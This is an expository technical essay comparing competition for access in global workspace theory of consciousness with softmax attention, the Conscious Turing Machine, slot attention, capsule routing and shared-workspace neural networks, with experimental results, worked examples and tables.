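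The gates may also depend less on content than the word "threshold" suggests. Fu and colleagues averaged each head's gate over many tokens and found that the same small set of heads stayed the most open across datasets. But an average of 0.1 could come from a head that is always slightly open or from one that opens fully at one token in ten, like the head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes.

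A single gate for all the heads in a layer would be more like the common entrance to a global workspace. The nearest test of this is Qiu and colleagues' shared gate, which performed slightly worse than separate gates. That gate still took a separate value at each position, so information from a word that was blocked at "it" could get through at the next token.

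## Competition for access in global workspace theory

In Baars's global workspace theory, processors throughout the system compete for access to a single workspace. Processors can also cooperate, so a candidate for access can be a coalition, a group of processors that support the same content. Baars and Franklin (2003) include the workspace's ability to integrate such inputs among the theory's minimal assumptions.

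Some systems influence the outcome of the competition without competing themselves. Baars calls them contexts. One example is a map in the right parietal lobe that gives visual scenes their spatial layout, though we don't see the map itself.

Competition for the global workspace differs from competition in an attention head because it involves coalitions. As Maia and Cleeremans point out, the neurons in a winning coalition excite one another, so belonging to the coalition can itself raise a neuron's firing rate. In an attention head, if ten positions carry the same fact, their attention weights add up, but none of them raises another's score.

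### From coalitions to ignition

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned Baars's theory into claims about neurons. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the workspace as a network of neurons with long-range connections that extends through much of the brain but is densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. The network amplifies one selected representation, sustains it and shares it across the cortex.

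Access depends on the strength of the stimulus and on top-down amplification by attention. In *Conscious, Preconscious, and Subliminal Processing* (2006), Dehaene, Changeux, Naccache and colleagues therefore distinguished two ways a stimulus can fail to gain access. A subliminal stimulus is too weak to gain access even if the person attends to it. A preconscious stimulus is strong enough, but the person is attending to something else, so it may still gain access a moment later if attention shifts to it.

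A stimulus below the threshold sets off only a brief wave of activity in specialized circuits. One that crosses the threshold causes ignition, in which activity amplifies itself about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus and tips into a sustained state across many areas, including the circuits that first extracted the information. Dehaene and Naccache allow contents to vary in intensity within the workspace, but they treat entry as all-or-none.

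In a model that Dehaene and colleagues published in 2003, one circuit produces both the threshold and the competition. Maia and Cleeremans explain that each of two stimuli has its own pathway through four stages. Each stage excites the next, and later stages excite earlier ones, so activity that reaches the top sustains itself briefly. In the two highest stages, the pathways also inhibit each other. If the second stimulus arrives while the first is still active there, the early stages process it, but inhibition prevents the higher stages from processing it effectively.

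Maia and Cleeremans attribute the all-or-none result to the nonlinear effects of this inhibition, which can turn graded differences in the input into a clear win or loss. The model has no sustained bias from the prefrontal cortex, and Dehaene and colleagues acknowledged that it would need attentional biases to explain more of the evidence.

### The same sound, heard or missed

If access is all or none, a stimulus at the threshold should sometimes cause ignition and sometimes not. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, tested this with 20 people who listened for vowels in continuous noise. They identified each vowel and rated its audibility on a continuous scale while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

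Average activity can't settle the question, because it can rise steeply around the threshold whether or not there are two separate states. Sergent and colleagues therefore measured how much responses to the same sound varied from trial to trial. Suppose that a sound produces the high state on a fraction $h$ of trials, and that average activity in the two states differs by $d$. The switching between states then adds

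$$h(1-h)\,d^2$$

to the variance. This is largest when $h$ is one half and disappears when the sound always or never causes ignition. A bifurcation, meaning a split into two states, should therefore produce a peak in variability at the threshold.

The audibility ratings had this peak in every participant. Near the threshold, they clustered around 0% and above 50%, with few in between. Brain activity followed a smooth, single-state model for the first 250 milliseconds. For most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds, the bifurcation model described the group best, with an estimated probability above 95%. The fitted model also predicted whether a person would report hearing the vowel, although Sergent and colleagues had not used the reports to fit it.

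Reporting is a yes-or-no decision and could have created the split. In separate sessions, participants heard the same sounds while they did unrelated tasks. The two-state pattern remained but moved to louder sounds, as we would expect if attention normally lowers the threshold. At random moments the participants said what was on their minds, and 19% of the time it was the sound. Activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after a sound predicted these answers better than chance.

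This is good evidence for a threshold in hearing, and it doesn't depend on a task. It is weaker evidence for competition, because each trial contained only one vowel.

### Waiting for a place

Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, studied what happens when two contents need the workspace at nearly the same time. In the attentional blink, people often miss the second of two targets that appear within about half a second of each other. In the psychological refractory period, they respond late to the second of two closely spaced stimuli. Marti and colleagues suspected that the same bottleneck causes both effects.

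Participants heard a high or low tone and then, 100 to 900 milliseconds later, saw a Y or a Z in a rapid stream of other letters. They had to respond as fast as possible to the tone and then to the letter. With identical stimuli, they responded late to the letter on some trials and missed it on others. When the letter came 100 milliseconds after the tone instead of 200, they responded to it almost no sooner, because their response time grew by about 100 milliseconds. They also missed the letter more often when they were slow to respond to the tone, except at the longest interval between the two.

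In magnetic recordings of brain activity, responses that peaked about 270 and 350 milliseconds after the letter did not differ significantly between missed and late-response trials. Even when people missed the letter, their brains had begun to distinguish it from the distractors. Two later responses came late when people saw the letter and were sharply reduced when they missed it. The last of these strongly involved frontal cortex.

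Marti and colleagues explain this with a sensory buffer, a short-lived store that holds the letter while the brain processes the tone. The person can still perceive the letter after a short wait, but if the wait is too long, its trace fades and the person misses it. The letter can therefore lose because the tone already occupies the workspace, even if the letter is no weaker than the tone. This can't happen in softmax, because all the candidates for a query enter the same sum and none holds a place from an earlier competition.

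The recordings also fit a queue for the workspace better than two contents sharing it. If processing of the tone and the letter had overlapped, with each getting part of a common resource, we might expect the late responses to the letter to last longer. They came later but did not last significantly longer. However, this analysis included only ten people, so it could have missed a modest lengthening.

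The bottleneck might also lie in choosing a response rather than in becoming aware of the letter. Marti and colleagues can explain both effects together only by assuming that the stage that handles one task at a time is also the stage of conscious access. They counted a letter as missed when the person gave no response, which doesn't distinguish failing to become aware of the letter from failing to choose a response. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink*, a later paper, further complicates the idea of a single bottleneck with evidence that the blink affects detection and discrimination through separable neural processes.

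### Challenges to ignition

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the neuronal theory. Supporters of the two rival theories agreed on predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

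The workspace prediction is that the prefrontal cortex should ignite briefly between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after a picture appears, and again when it disappears. In between, activity should return to baseline while the brain keeps the content in a silent form. Of 655 electrodes in or on the prefrontal cortex of patients, 123 responded when a picture appeared. None showed the predicted pair of responses. An exploratory analysis found one electrode that did, but its responses came too early, at about 0.15 seconds.

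The prefrontal cortex also carried less of the content than the theory requires. The team could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy using electrodes implanted in prefrontal cortex, and with more than 95% accuracy using those in posterior areas. They could tell which way a face was pointing only from the posterior electrodes. The rival theory, which places consciousness mainly in posterior cortex, also failed a central prediction.

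*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that insensitive recordings can't explain the missing second ignition, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared and other areas responded when they disappeared. It also notes that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. Dehaene and Naccache still list ignition among the well-established signatures of conscious access.

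One possible defence is that the task gave participants no reason to attend to a picture's disappearance, so the disappearance may never have entered the workspace as a new content. This would be consistent with ignition, but the theory's supporters would have to give up a prediction they had accepted beforehand. The experiment also doesn't contradict the results with vowels. Every picture was easy to see and appeared alone, so the experiment tested how the brain maintains and replaces a winner, rather than how a stimulus crosses the threshold or competes with others.

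The duration of ignition is also in doubt because studies disagree on whether a sustained state follows when nobody has to respond. Cohen (2024) compared visual awareness with and without reports and found a signal at about 250 to 300 milliseconds that tracked awareness in both conditions. A later brain wave called the P3b, and sustained patterns of activity, appeared only when people had to report. Sergent and colleagues also found no P3-like wave without a task, but they still found other activity that lasted until about 700 milliseconds. The two studies do agree on when a difference related to awareness appears.

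Ferrante and colleagues note that they tested the theory's proposed biology, not its computational core. Supporters of the theory could revise their view of the prefrontal cortex and still hold that contents compete to enter a shared workspace, which admits one at a time. A comparison with an artificial network depends mainly on that computational claim.

### A lottery with one winner

Computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum formalized a version of the claim as a machine in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2022). Their Conscious Turing Machine has a very large number of processors and a short-term memory that holds exactly one item, called a chunk. At each clock tick, every processor submits a chunk containing some content and a weight for its importance.

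The chunks meet in pairs in a tournament tree. From the weights, the machine computes a non-negative strength $f$ for each chunk. When chunks $a$ and $b$ meet, a biased coin decides between them, and $a$ wins with probability

$$\frac{f_a}{f_a + f_b}$$

Under the additive rule that Blum and Blum analyse, the winner moves up with its own content but with the combined strength of both chunks. As a result, a chunk's chance of winning the whole tournament is its share of the total strength, wherever it starts in the tree:

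$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

In the running example, "chicken", "road" and "because" have strengths of 7.39, 4.48 and 1, the exponentials of their scores. If "chicken" meets "road" first, it wins with probability 7.39/11.87. It then takes their combined strength of 11.87 into the match with "because", which it wins with probability 11.87/12.87. Its chance of winning both matches is therefore 7.39/12.87, or 0.574, which is its softmax weight. If "road" and "because" meet first, "chicken" faces a winner with their combined strength of 5.48 and again wins with probability 0.574. If winners kept only their own strengths, the chance for "chicken" would be 0.55 in the first order and 0.67 in the second.

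This is exactly the softmax formula when the strengths are exponentials of scores, although the machine doesn't require exponentials. An attention head blends the contents, but the machine draws one chunk and broadcasts it to all its processors. The other chunks contribute nothing to that broadcast, even in the roughly 8% of draws that "because" wins.

The Conscious Turing Machine also lacks ignition. If every processor submits a very weak chunk, one chunk still wins, because only the shares matter. The winner doesn't grow stronger by being ahead, and it holds its place for one tick unless its content wins again. So the machine has workspace theory's single place and broadcast, but its rule for choosing winners is relative, like softmax.

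### Competition without a separate workspace

Maia and Cleeremans agree with Dehaene and Baars that the winning coalition of neurons determines what a person is conscious of, but they doubt that the brain consists of specialized modules joined by a workspace. Connections run in both directions at every level of the cortex, which makes strongly isolated modules unlikely. In the McGurk effect, for instance, seeing a speaker's lips changes the speech sound a person hears.

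On one account, the whole network settles into a stable state that fits both the current input and the knowledge stored in its connections. The contents of consciousness are whatever belongs to that state. A content doesn't have to enter a separate store first, because a coalition that wins across the whole network already influences much of the brain. Attention is one of the factors that bias the competition, but a salient stimulus can win without it.

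Losing representations tend to fade quickly. Maia and Cleeremans cite binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and people usually report one or the other, not a mixture. Block has suggested that losing coalitions might still contribute to experience. Maia and Cleeremans reject this because experience seems unified to them, but they admit that people couldn't report experiences from losing coalitions if they had them. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, and both sides can accept that the losing coalitions lack access.

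Maia and Cleeremans say that their difference from Dehaene may be a matter of emphasis, since his workspace neurons are also widely distributed. The threshold experiments can't easily distinguish the two accounts, because both predict an all-or-none result. The choice between them matters more for a transformer. If Maia and Cleeremans are right, a transformer's lack of a separate store would not be an obstacle to access, but the lack of any settling between areas within a single pass would be.

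### Features to look for

The three accounts suggest the following questions to ask of any proposed competition for access.

| Feature | Neuronal workspace | Conscious Turing Machine | Maia and Cleeremans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who competes? | Contents, each carried by a coalition | Chunks, one from each processor | Coalitions of neurons across the brain |
| For what? | Entry to a shared workspace, and broadcast | The only place in short-term memory, and broadcast | A part in the brain's overall stable state |
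| How many contests? | One for the whole system | One for the whole system at each tick | One for the whole system |
| What threshold? | Ignition | None | No separate gate, but inhibition makes the result nearly all or none |
| How long does the winner last? | Long enough to be sustained, though the duration is disputed | One tick, unless it wins again | Until the network settles into another state |
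| What happens to losers? | Inhibition keeps them out; some wait briefly and then fade | They are not broadcast, but their processors can submit them again | They usually fade quickly |

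## Slot attention: receivers that compete to explain inputs

In an attention head, positions compete for each query's weight, but queries don't compete with one another. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) reversed this in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, where a small set of vectors, called slots, act as queries and compete for each part of an image. The aim is for each slot to represent one object, without anyone labelling the objects in advance.

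Slot attention has only a few places for contents, and its competition runs over several rounds. In both respects it is closer to a global workspace than an attention head is, though standard language models don't use it.

### One round, step by step

An image network first turns the picture into $N$ feature vectors, one for each location. Slot attention then draws starting vectors for $K$ slots at random from a single learned distribution. Without these random differences, the slots would stay identical in every round. All the slots share the same learned parameters, so any slot can represent any object, and users can change the number of slots after training.

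In each round, every slot supplies a query, and every location supplies a key and a value. The score $s_{nk}$ between location $n$ and slot $k$ is a scaled dot product, as in a transformer. The softmax, however, runs over the slots:

$$\gamma_{nk} = \frac{e^{s_{nk}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{s_{nl}}}$$

These shares add up to one for each location, but not for each slot. The next step therefore divides each share by the slot's total and uses the results as weights in an average of the values $v_n$:

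$$w_{nk} = \frac{\gamma_{nk}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \gamma_{mk}}, \qquad u_k = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_{nk}\, v_n$$

A gated recurrent unit, a small network with learned gates, combines $u_k$ with the slot's previous vector and controls how much of that old vector to keep. The updated slots then produce new queries. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

### Two slots and three inputs

Suppose slot A's exponentiated scores for three inputs are 8, 1 and 1, and slot B's are 1, 8 and 1. The table compares ordinary attention, which normalizes over the inputs, with the two steps of slot attention.

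| | Slot | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over inputs | A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Softmax over slots | A | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| | B | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Softmax over slots, then renormalized | A | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| | B | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

In ordinary attention, both slots give the third input almost no weight. In slot attention they split it evenly, and it then makes up a third of what each slot receives. Slot attention must assign every input to some slot, whereas in ordinary attention all the queries can give the same input almost no weight.

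The slots also affect each other. If B's exponentiated score for the third input rises from 1 to 4, A's share of that input falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and that input's weight in A's average falls from a third to a sixth. In ordinary attention, A's weights would stay the same.

But a slot can win an input that it matches badly if no other slot matches it better. If both exponentiated scores for the third input were 0.01 instead of 1, ordinary attention would reduce its weight to about 0.001, while slot attention would still split it evenly. Only the differences between the slots' scores matter, so softmax can't select nothing here either.

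Ding, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Attention that does not Explain Away*, applied the same two divisions to transformer heads and showed that they guarantee each input a combined weight of at least $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of inputs. This is because an input's shares add up to one, and each share is divided by its receiver's total, which can't exceed $S$. Ordinary attention has no such minimum. In a one-head model that used it to answer questions about pictures, most of the 100 inputs had a combined weight below one hundred-millionth.

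The guarantee is weak when there are many inputs. For a picture with 16,384 locations, the minimum is about 0.00006, so a slot that wins thousands of locations may take almost nothing from each.

### How slots move apart

The rounds can separate slots that start out matching the same input. In an invented example, the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two slots start at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), so both match the first input better than the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, each slot's new vector is the average of the inputs it receives, and all dot products are multiplied by 4. The table shows how the first entry of the second slot's vector changes. This entry is the amount of the first input that the slot contains.

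| Softmax over | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Slots | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

With softmax over the inputs, the slots don't affect each other, and the second slot repeats the Hopfield example that started at (0.6, 0.4). Both slots settle on the first input, and neither reads much of the second. With softmax over the slots, the first slot gets more of the first input because it matches that input slightly better. That leaves the second slot with more of the second input, and the gap grows each round.

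Locatello and colleagues saw a similar progression in trained networks. After one round, a slot's attention still covered parts of several objects, but by the second round the slots had begun to specialize. Adding rounds at test time generally improved the results, most clearly in crowded scenes.

The rounds may not be essential, though. *Simplified priors for Object-Centric Learning* (2024) reports results comparable to other methods' on standard tests, using a simplified slot attention layer that doesn't iterate. Its method also uses max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small region, so some competition still happens before the slots.

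### Explaining away and capsule networks

When one cause accounts for an observation, other possible causes become less likely, which is called explaining away. For example, wet grass suggests rain, but less so once we know the sprinkler was on. Similarly, in slot attention, a slot that matches a location well reduces the other slots' attention weights for that location.

Ding and colleagues use "explains away" for a different effect, in which ordinary attention gives an input almost no weight because other inputs already account for the output. Slot attention prevents this effect by making the receivers compete.

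Capsule networks had used competition between receivers three years earlier. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) defines a capsule as a group of neurons whose joint activity represents one object or part. Each lower capsule computes a prediction for every parent in the layer above, and a softmax over the parents divides its output among them. Each parent adds up the predictions it receives. If a prediction agrees with the parent's resulting vector, measured by their dot product, that parent's score rises and it receives more of the lower capsule's output in the next round, which tends to increase the agreement further.

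Sabour and colleagues tested this on images of two handwritten digits printed on top of each other, with bounding boxes that overlapped by 80% on average. A conventional network made errors on 8.1% of the images, a capsule network with one round of routing on 7.5%, and one with three rounds on 5.2%. In an image of an 8 and a 1, the loop of the 8 didn't activate the capsule for 0, because the 8 already accounted for it. But the competition wasn't exclusive, since the network could assign a pixel to both digits if each digit had other support.

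The need to account for everything became a disadvantage on CIFAR-10, whose small photographs have varied backgrounds. Sabour and colleagues found that adding a "none-of-the-above" option to the routing softmax helped. This option acts as an attention sink on the receiving side, because it takes whatever no capsule should explain.

*Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing* (Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) brought capsules closer to attention by computing the routing weights directly from dot products. Its network reached 95.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as a standard image network with six times as many parameters. Locatello and colleagues call it the capsule model most similar to slot attention. The main difference is that slots are interchangeable, while each capsule specializes in one type of object because each pair of capsules has its own learned transformation.

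### Tests on simple scenes

In the object discovery experiments, Locatello and colleagues trained a network to compress an image into slots and reconstruct it. A decoder turned each slot into a partial picture and a mask, and the network combined these into a full image. Ignoring the background, they compared the masks with the true objects using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0% for a random grouping of pixels and 100% for a perfect one.

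| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8% | 91.3% | 99.5% |
| IODINE | 98.8% | 76.7% | 99.2% |
| MONet | 96.2% | 90.4% | – |
| Slots filled by an ordinary feedforward network | 60.4% | 60.3% | 25.1% |

CLEVR6 contains rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, and the other two sets contain flat shapes. Slot attention matched or beat IODINE and MONet, the leading earlier methods, and trained on CLEVR6 in about a day, compared with a week for IODINE on the same number of GPUs. The Tetrominoes result leaves out one of five training runs, in which the network divided the images into stripes.

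That failed run points to a limitation that Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, which is that nothing in slot attention defines an object. The method groups whatever features make the training task easier, which could be colors or regions of the image.

In the test most relevant to the comparison with ordinary attention, Locatello and colleagues changed only the direction of the softmax, normalizing over the inputs instead of the slots. Each slot's weights then no longer depended on the other slots, and performance fell considerably on both object discovery and property prediction. The slots still received averages of the inputs and were still updated over several rounds, so this is good evidence that competition between slots matters. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2022), in *Towards Self-Supervised Learning of Global and Object-Centric Representations*, also found competition important for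 discovering objects in CLEVR scenes.

Competition explains only part of the result. Locatello and colleagues also tried a version without the recurrent unit, the learned query, key and value matrices, or the rescaling of vectors. This reduces slot attention to a form of soft k-means, which assigns each point to clusters in proportion to how well it fits them. This version scored 75.5% on CLEVR6, well above the feedforward network but far below full slot attention.

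*Inverted-Attention Transformers can Learn Object Representations* started from a standard transformer and looked for the smallest set of changes that would let it match specialized slot models.

### Too many slots

With more slots than objects, several slots may split one object. Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, traced part of this problem to the second division. Networks trained with seven slots on CLEVR6 separated objects less well when given more than nine slots.

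The average $u_k$ doesn't measure how much of the image a slot has won. A slot that wins one location and a slot that wins half the image can receive the same average if the values are alike. Krimmel and colleagues compare this with a clustering method in which clusters that have won few points compete less strongly in the next round. Slot attention can't reliably learn such a rule, because averaging discards how much each slot has won.

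Their simplest remedy is to divide every slot's sum by the number of locations $N$ instead of by the slot's own total:

$$u_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \gamma_{nk}\, v_n$$

A slot that wins little of the image then receives a small update. For almost all settings of the learned parameters, this update provably preserves the slot's share of the image. Locatello and colleagues found a plain sum worse than the average, but they apparently didn't divide the sum by anything, and a sum over thousands of locations can be very large. A second remedy is to learn the scale during training.

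Krimmel and colleagues trained networks on scenes with few objects and tested them with 24 slots on scenes with up to 23. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, again excluding the background.

| Training | Average | Sum divided by $N$ | Sum with learned scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 objects, 11 slots | 0.647 | 0.722 | 0.725 |
| Up to 6 objects, 11 slots | 0.640 | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| Up to 6 objects, 7 slots | 0.741 | 0.797 | 0.809 |

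Both remedies helped in every row, but so did training with fewer slots. The original average trained with seven slots beat both remedies trained with eleven. Krimmel and colleagues suggest that having fewer slots pushes the network to give each object its own. On CLEVR6, however, two of the five runs with each remedy divided the image by region instead of by object, and Krimmel and colleagues excluded these runs from their analysis. No method was consistently better when the scores for the larger scenes included the background.

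*When Slots Compete* (2026) proposes merging slots whose attention overlaps. This can reunite an object that was split across slots. But if the image network gives two different objects similar features, their slots may overlap and the method may merge them by mistake.

Another option is to normalize in both directions. *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024), a survey, notes that part of slot attention amounts to one step of the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternates the two divisions until both sets of totals reach fixed values. If those values are equal for all slots, the slots cannot match objects of different sizes. For example, if there are two slots, and one object covers nine locations while another covers one, each slot must take a total of five. The small object's slot must then take the equivalent of at least four locations from the large object.

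Ding and colleagues found that extra Sinkhorn steps made their transformers slower without improving them. According to Krimmel and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used the algorithm in slot attention in 2023, but this made the method considerably more complex, and they didn't test whether it helped when the number of slots changed.

### Slots on top of pretrained vision models

Results on rendered solids didn't carry over to photographs. Locatello and colleagues expected their network to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds. *When Slots Compete* reports how well the best-matching region overlaps each object in two photograph collections, VOC and COCO. The original method scores 24.6 on VOC and 17.2 on COCO, while Top-Down Slot Attention, a 2024 variant, scores 43.9 and 33.0.

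Much of the recent work uses features that a pretrained vision model computes from an image, instead of raw pixels. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes an influential design called DINOSAUR, in which the slots have to reconstruct these features instead of the image. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) runs standard slot attention on features from DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, and leaves DINOv2 unchanged. The three slot models analysed in *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) also learned by reconstructing DINOv2 features.

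Slot attention is therefore now used more as a stage after a large pretrained model than as an alternative to one. This makes success on photographs harder to interpret. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* chose DINOv2 because its features already correspond well to the boundaries of objects, and *FORLA* (2025) likewise calls the feature maps of the DINO models ideal for object discovery. If the features already group much of the image into objects, the competition between slots contributes less. The tests on simple scenes, where the image network learned together with the slots, are better evidence of the competition's effect.

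### Few places, but no broadcast

Slots resemble places in a workspace because there are few of them, any slot can hold any content, and a small early lead can grow over the rounds. The comparison between training with seven slots and with eleven suggests that the number of slots also affects what the network learns.

A global workspace excludes some contents when there isn't room for them, but slot attention can't. If an image has six objects and the network has four slots, the features of all six still have to go somewhere, so at least one slot must mix objects or several slots must share them. Limited capacity therefore makes the contents coarser.

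The slots compete for shares of each input location, not to be the one slot whose content the rest of the system receives. With 16,384 locations, each round consists of 16,384 separate contests, and all the slots hold content at the end. The slots influence one another only through this competition, since no step sends one slot's content to the others. In the object discovery network, the decoder then processes each slot separately. Locatello and colleagues suggest adding direct communication between slots for scenes in which objects interact, and networks built around a shared workspace include a broadcast step that does this.

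## Which side competes, and for what

Attention heads, slot attention and the global workspace all involve competition, but they differ in what competes and what it competes for. In a fourth arrangement, the shared-workspace network, softmax attention fills a small common store that every part of the network then reads.

| Arrangement | Who competes? | For what? | What decides? | Where does the result go? |
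|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Positions | A share of what one query reads in one head | That query's match with each key | One position's residual stream |
| Slot attention | Slots | A share of each input location | Each slot's match with that location | Each slot keeps what it wins |
| Shared-workspace network | Specialists, which may be modules or positions | A place in a few common slots | The specialists' match with what the slots already hold | All specialists |
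| Global workspace theory | Contents | Entry to one store | Mutual inhibition, biased by attention | All processors that can use it |

In the neuronal version of global workspace theory, nothing corresponds to the query. Attention can favor a content, but mutual inhibition between coalitions of neurons determines the outcome.

The table also separates attention from access. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the workspace as a common space of fixed capacity and attentional control as the policy for admitting relevant information to it. On this description, attention belongs in the column for what decides, while access depends on where the result goes. An attention head could select well without giving the winner access to more than one position.

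### Specialists that write to common slots

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a network modelled on global workspace theory. In an ordinary transformer, each position reads the other positions directly. Goyal and colleagues replaced these direct reads with a store of a few vectors, called memory slots. In their transformer version, each position is a specialist, and each layer performs two steps.

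In the first step, specialists compete to write. Each slot forms a query from its current content, and each specialist supplies a key and a value. If the rows of $M$ are the slots and the rows of $R$ are the specialists, the new material for the slots is

$$\tilde M = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(M W^q)(R W^k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) R\, W^v$$

The softmax runs over the specialists, so they compete for each slot, whereas in slot attention the slots compete with one another. Every specialist contributes something in the soft version, but only the $k$ specialists with the highest scores write in the top-k version. Learned gates then set how much of its old content each slot keeps.

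The second step is the broadcast. Each specialist forms a query, reads the slots through another softmax and adds the result to its own state. All specialists can read the same slots, but each computes its own weighted mixture of them.

In one of their tests, the network had to decide whether three clusters of points formed an equilateral triangle. They cut each image into 256 patches and added one position to collect the answer. With 4 heads, ordinary attention runs 1,028 contests per layer, each with 257 candidates. With 8 slots, the workspace version runs 32 contests to write to the slots and 1,028 to read from them. That is slightly more contests in total, but the reading contests all have the same eight candidates. With top-k writing, a patch that isn't selected can't pass information to any other patch through that layer.

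Goyal and colleagues report that the workspace version learned the triangle task faster and more accurately than an ordinary transformer. The benefit was much smaller for tracking an object through a video, even while other objects covered it. The ordinary transformer was right 70.8% of the time, the top-k version 71.1% and the soft version 71.3%, which are differences within the reported spread between runs. The capacity limit was also loose, because each video came as ten inputs, the store had eight slots, and the top-k version let five inputs write.

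A bouncing-balls task provides better evidence that capacity matters. Goyal and colleagues added a workspace to a modular network and varied the number of slots. The table shows how well the network separated the balls, measured by the adjusted Rand index.

| Number of slots | No workspace | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

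Goyal and colleagues take the drop in performance at ten slots as support for limited capacity. But two slots performed worse than no workspace, so the result is better evidence for a suitable capacity than for a small one.

The slots also keep their content from layer to layer. When Goyal and colleagues cleared them at every layer, the network learned to answer questions about images much more slowly. A slot's query comes from its content, so what the workspace already holds affects what enters next. A softmax over positions has no stored workspace content to influence selection in this way, although earlier layers do affect its query.

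For text, this design conflicts with the causal mask, so Goyal and colleagues suggest keeping a separate workspace for each position. A text of 1,000 tokens would then have 1,000 workspaces. Each would serve one position and admit information only from that position and earlier ones, so the specialists would no longer all share one workspace.

### Top-k writing in the Associative Transformer

*Associative Transformer* (Sun, Ochiai and colleagues, 2023) made the competition to write to the workspace much harder to win. It kept the ordinary attention of an image transformer and added a workspace layer after it. This layer pools the patches of all the images the network processes together. For a set of small photographs, that meant about 32,800 patches from 512 images.

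The store holds 32 short vectors, which Sun and colleagues call priors. The priors act as queries, and only the 512 patches with the highest attention scores in a head can write to the store. The layer then mixes one part new material with nine parts old, so the store changes slowly. For the broadcast, one step of Hopfield retrieval moves every patch closer to the stored vectors it resembles.

Sun and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time in their smallest network. The table gives average accuracy on three image classification tasks.

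| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete network | 79.7% |
| Store reset at intervals during training | 79.1% |
| Ordinary attention for the broadcast instead of Hopfield retrieval | 78.5% |
| No workspace layer | 77.4% |
| Dense attention instead of top-k writing | 73.8% |
| No ordinary self-attention | 73.3% |

The network did worse with a store that had no top-k limit than with no store, which is good evidence that restricting entry helped. But it did worst without its ordinary attention, so the workspace supplemented that attention but could not replace it.

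The largest gain came on questions about how the shapes in an image relate to one another. The small network answered 76.8% of them correctly, compared with 51.8% for an ordinary transformer of similar size and 73.4% for Goyal and colleagues' design.

On the triangle task, however, Sun and colleagues' version of that earlier design reached only 91.7%, while every ordinary transformer they tested exceeded 99%. Goyal and colleagues had found the workspace better. The two comparisons used networks of different sizes and cut the images into different patches, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the workspace's advantage evidently depends on the set-up.

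There are also reasons to doubt that the Associative Transformer's store works like a global workspace. Patches from unrelated photographs compete with one another, so whether a patch gets in depends on which other pictures are in the batch. Sun and colleagues also freeze the store after training. When they disabled the writing attention at test time, accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on three tasks, by 1.4 on pictures of pets and by 1.7 on the relational questions. The attention therefore made little difference on most of the tasks, although they cite these results as evidence that it matters at test time. The broadcast seems to deliver mainly what the network learned in training, so the store is more like long-term memory than a workspace holding the current winner.

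### One softmax for a whole network

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a small language model in which a single softmax serves every reader. Of its four modules, one has records of who holds each object, another has records of where each person is, and two have none. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both sets of records, and the modules can exchange information only through the workspace.

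In each of four rounds, every module submits a message, and a softmax divides the weight among the four messages and an empty option. All the modules then receive the same mixture:

$$b = \sum_e \pi_e\, p_e$$

Here $p_e$ is the message from module $e$ and $\pi_e$ is its weight. An attention head's output has the same form, but this model uses one set of weights per round for the whole network, whereas a transformer has a separate set for each query in each head. Softmax is therefore compatible with a workspace. An attention head lacks a recipient shared by all the readers, although this model still sends out a blend of messages rather than a single winner.

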